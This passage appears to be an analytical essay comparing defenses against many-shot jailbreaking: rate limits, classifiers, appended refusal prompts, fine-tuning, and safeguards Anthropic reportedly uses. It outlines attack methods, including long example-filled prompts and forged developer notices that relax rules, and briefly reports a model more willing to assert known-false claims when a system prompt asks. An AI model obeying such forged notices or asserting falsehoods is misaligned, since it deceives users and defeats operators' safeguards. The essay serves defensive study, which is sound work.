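Customers can also slow down or ban users who keep attempting jailbreaks. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A ban after three attempts lowers that to 27%, though the benefit shrinks if the attacker can easily open new accounts. Customers who would rather not build a filter can ask Anthropic to turn on its free real-time moderation.

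The provider can limit how customers edit prompts. To stop people from extracting Claude's hidden reasoning and training other models on it, Anthropic changed how its API handles edited conversations. It warned that software that rewrites earlier turns or injects reminders may need adjustment. A customer who adds a refusal after every message and deletes the previous copy is rewriting earlier turns. Leaving the old copies in place would avoid those deletions but make the conversation slightly longer.

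A publisher of open weights has the least control over how its model is used after release. It can publish a classifier alongside the model, as Meta does with Llama Guard, but can't make users run it. It therefore has good reason to train the model against many formats and very long prompts before release, even if a hosted model could do without that training.

### The case for training alone

The best argument for relying on training is that the main model has more information than a filter. It reads the whole prompt and can distinguish a moderator sorting 200 abusive messages from an attacker using those messages to get the model to write another. The developer also doesn't need a list of forbidden topics, a second model or extra text in every prompt. If training makes the slope zero, as it did on most of Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, a longer context window doesn't help the attacker,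 at least at the lengths they tested.

This argument relies on a result that Ackerman and Panickssery tested only with short attacks on a small model. It would be strong if the result held for full-length attacks on a large one. Training alone also provides no other defense when the model makes a mistake, and a developer who discovers a new weakness has to train and test the model again.

Developers can change a separate classifier faster. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, because of US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned on July 1 with a new classifier, which blocked the jailbreak that prompted the controls "in over 99% of cases". This is good evidence that a company can quickly block a known technique, but much weaker evidence about techniques the classifier wasn't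 built for, including many-shot jailbreaking.

Fable 5's biology classifier at first flagged many requests that were almost certainly harmless, because Anthropic had set a wide safety margin. Anthropic then updated the classifier, which greatly reduced these false alarms. Making such a precise correction by retraining the main model would be harder, since the same weights affect everything else the model does.

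### The case for changing the prompt alone

SafeEnd makes a good case for changing only the prompt, because the same short refusal worked on models from several companies with almost no overhead. Given those results, a developer might reasonably question whether fine-tuning against the attack would add much, particularly since newer models already have better safety training.

But "alone" is misleading, because all the models that Chen and colleagues tested had ordinary safety training. The Cautionary Warning Defense reminds the model of its principles, and a helpful-only model has no trained habit of refusing that the reminder could trigger. Changing the prompt can replace training against many-shot jailbreaking, but it probably can't replace safety training in general.

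An attacker who knows about the added text can also imitate it, since any user can end a message with a fake developer notice that relaxes the rules. Anthropic addresses this by telling Claude, in its instructions, that genuine reminders never reduce its restrictions. The model should therefore be suspicious of any notice that relaxes the rules, and a forged notice that tightens them does little harm beyond causing an unnecessary refusal. However, the model still has to follow this instruction after thousands of tokens of examples in which an assistant ignores such rules.

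A tendency to follow instructions does not always make a model safer. Anthropic reported that, in testing, Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that asked it to assert claims it knew were false. API customers normally write the system prompt, so an attacker with direct access can use the same channel as a defender.

Neither argument for using a single defense is very convincing for a company with access to the model's weights, because adding a refusal to the prompt creates so little overhead and fine-tuning covers prompts that the refusal misses. A customer without that access should still add the refusal, although having both defenses would be better.

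### What Anthropic says it uses

Anthropic has published less about which of its safeguards address many-shot jailbreaking than about the safeguards themselves. In the April 2024 post announcing the attack, Anil and colleagues wrote that they "have implemented mitigations on our systems" and were working on others. They described experiments with fine-tuning and prompt changes but did not identify which measures were already in use. They were still studying how the prompt changes affected the usefulness of the company's models, including the new Claude 3 family.

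Some press coverage went further than Anthropic's own wording. Halfacree's *LLM Guardrails Fall to a Simple "Many-Shot Jailbreaking" Attack, Anthropic Warns* states that both fine-tuning and the classification and modification of prompts are "implemented in Claude now". That may have been true, since a company could sensibly use a defense that only delays an attack. The success rates in the article came from an experiment, so they don't show how well the deployed system worked.

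By August 2025, Anthropic described combining methods much more explicitly. According to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the safeguards team can respond to a problem by changing the reward models used in training or the system prompts of finished models. Several classifiers run at once, each looking for a particular kind of harm. If one detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, for example, the system can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the reply.

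This resembles the approach that looked most promising in 2024, except that the instructions go in the system prompt, which normally comes first. If the system prompt also comes before a single message containing 200 shots, the added text would be in the position that worked worst for refusals on Llama.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains a system prompt dated November 9 that lists six reminders or warnings the model may receive when a classifier fires or another condition is met. They include a cyber warning, an ethics reminder and a reminder for long conversations. Anthropic appends the long-conversation reminder to the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, lists the same six.

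The long-conversation reminder is the closest of the six to the defenses that worked best in experiments, since it comes after the user's text and the system can repeat it as a conversation grows. Its stated purpose is broader than stopping jailbreaks, and the prompt doesn't give its wording. It may also do nothing against the basic attack, which arrives through the API as one long message. Anthropic's *System prompts*, the index to the published prompts, states that prompt updates don't apply to the API and that only one version for each current model is public. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that Claude also receives instructions missing from the published version, such as rules for ending an abusive conversation.

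Anthropic depends heavily on defenses outside the weights for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which is why Anthropic can offer it to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic evidently doesn't consider the model's training sufficient for general release in these subjects. With Mythos, it relies partly on checking who the users are.

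Fable's safeguards can also send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and some of the flagged requests were harmless. In a many-shot attack, the weaker model would presumably receive the shots as well, so it would still need training to resist them. If it failed, the attacker would get only a less capable model's answer.

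These extra safeguards don't cover every subject equally. In a post about Fable 5's return, Anthropic listed which cybersecurity harms its classifiers are and aren't designed to prevent. An attacker who uses many-shot prompts to get insults or help with fraud may therefore face fewer defenses than one who wants help with a cyberattack.

Anthropic reports its safety test results in system cards, the documents it releases with new models. The tests described in *Building safeguards for Claude* include conversations of many turns, but these are a poor substitute for a many-shot test because the model writes its own replies, which can help it keep refusing. A more informative test would use single prompts of 256, 1,000 and 3,000 shots, first with all the defenses on and then with each one switched off in turn. That would show how much each defense contributes and whether they fail on the same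 prompts.
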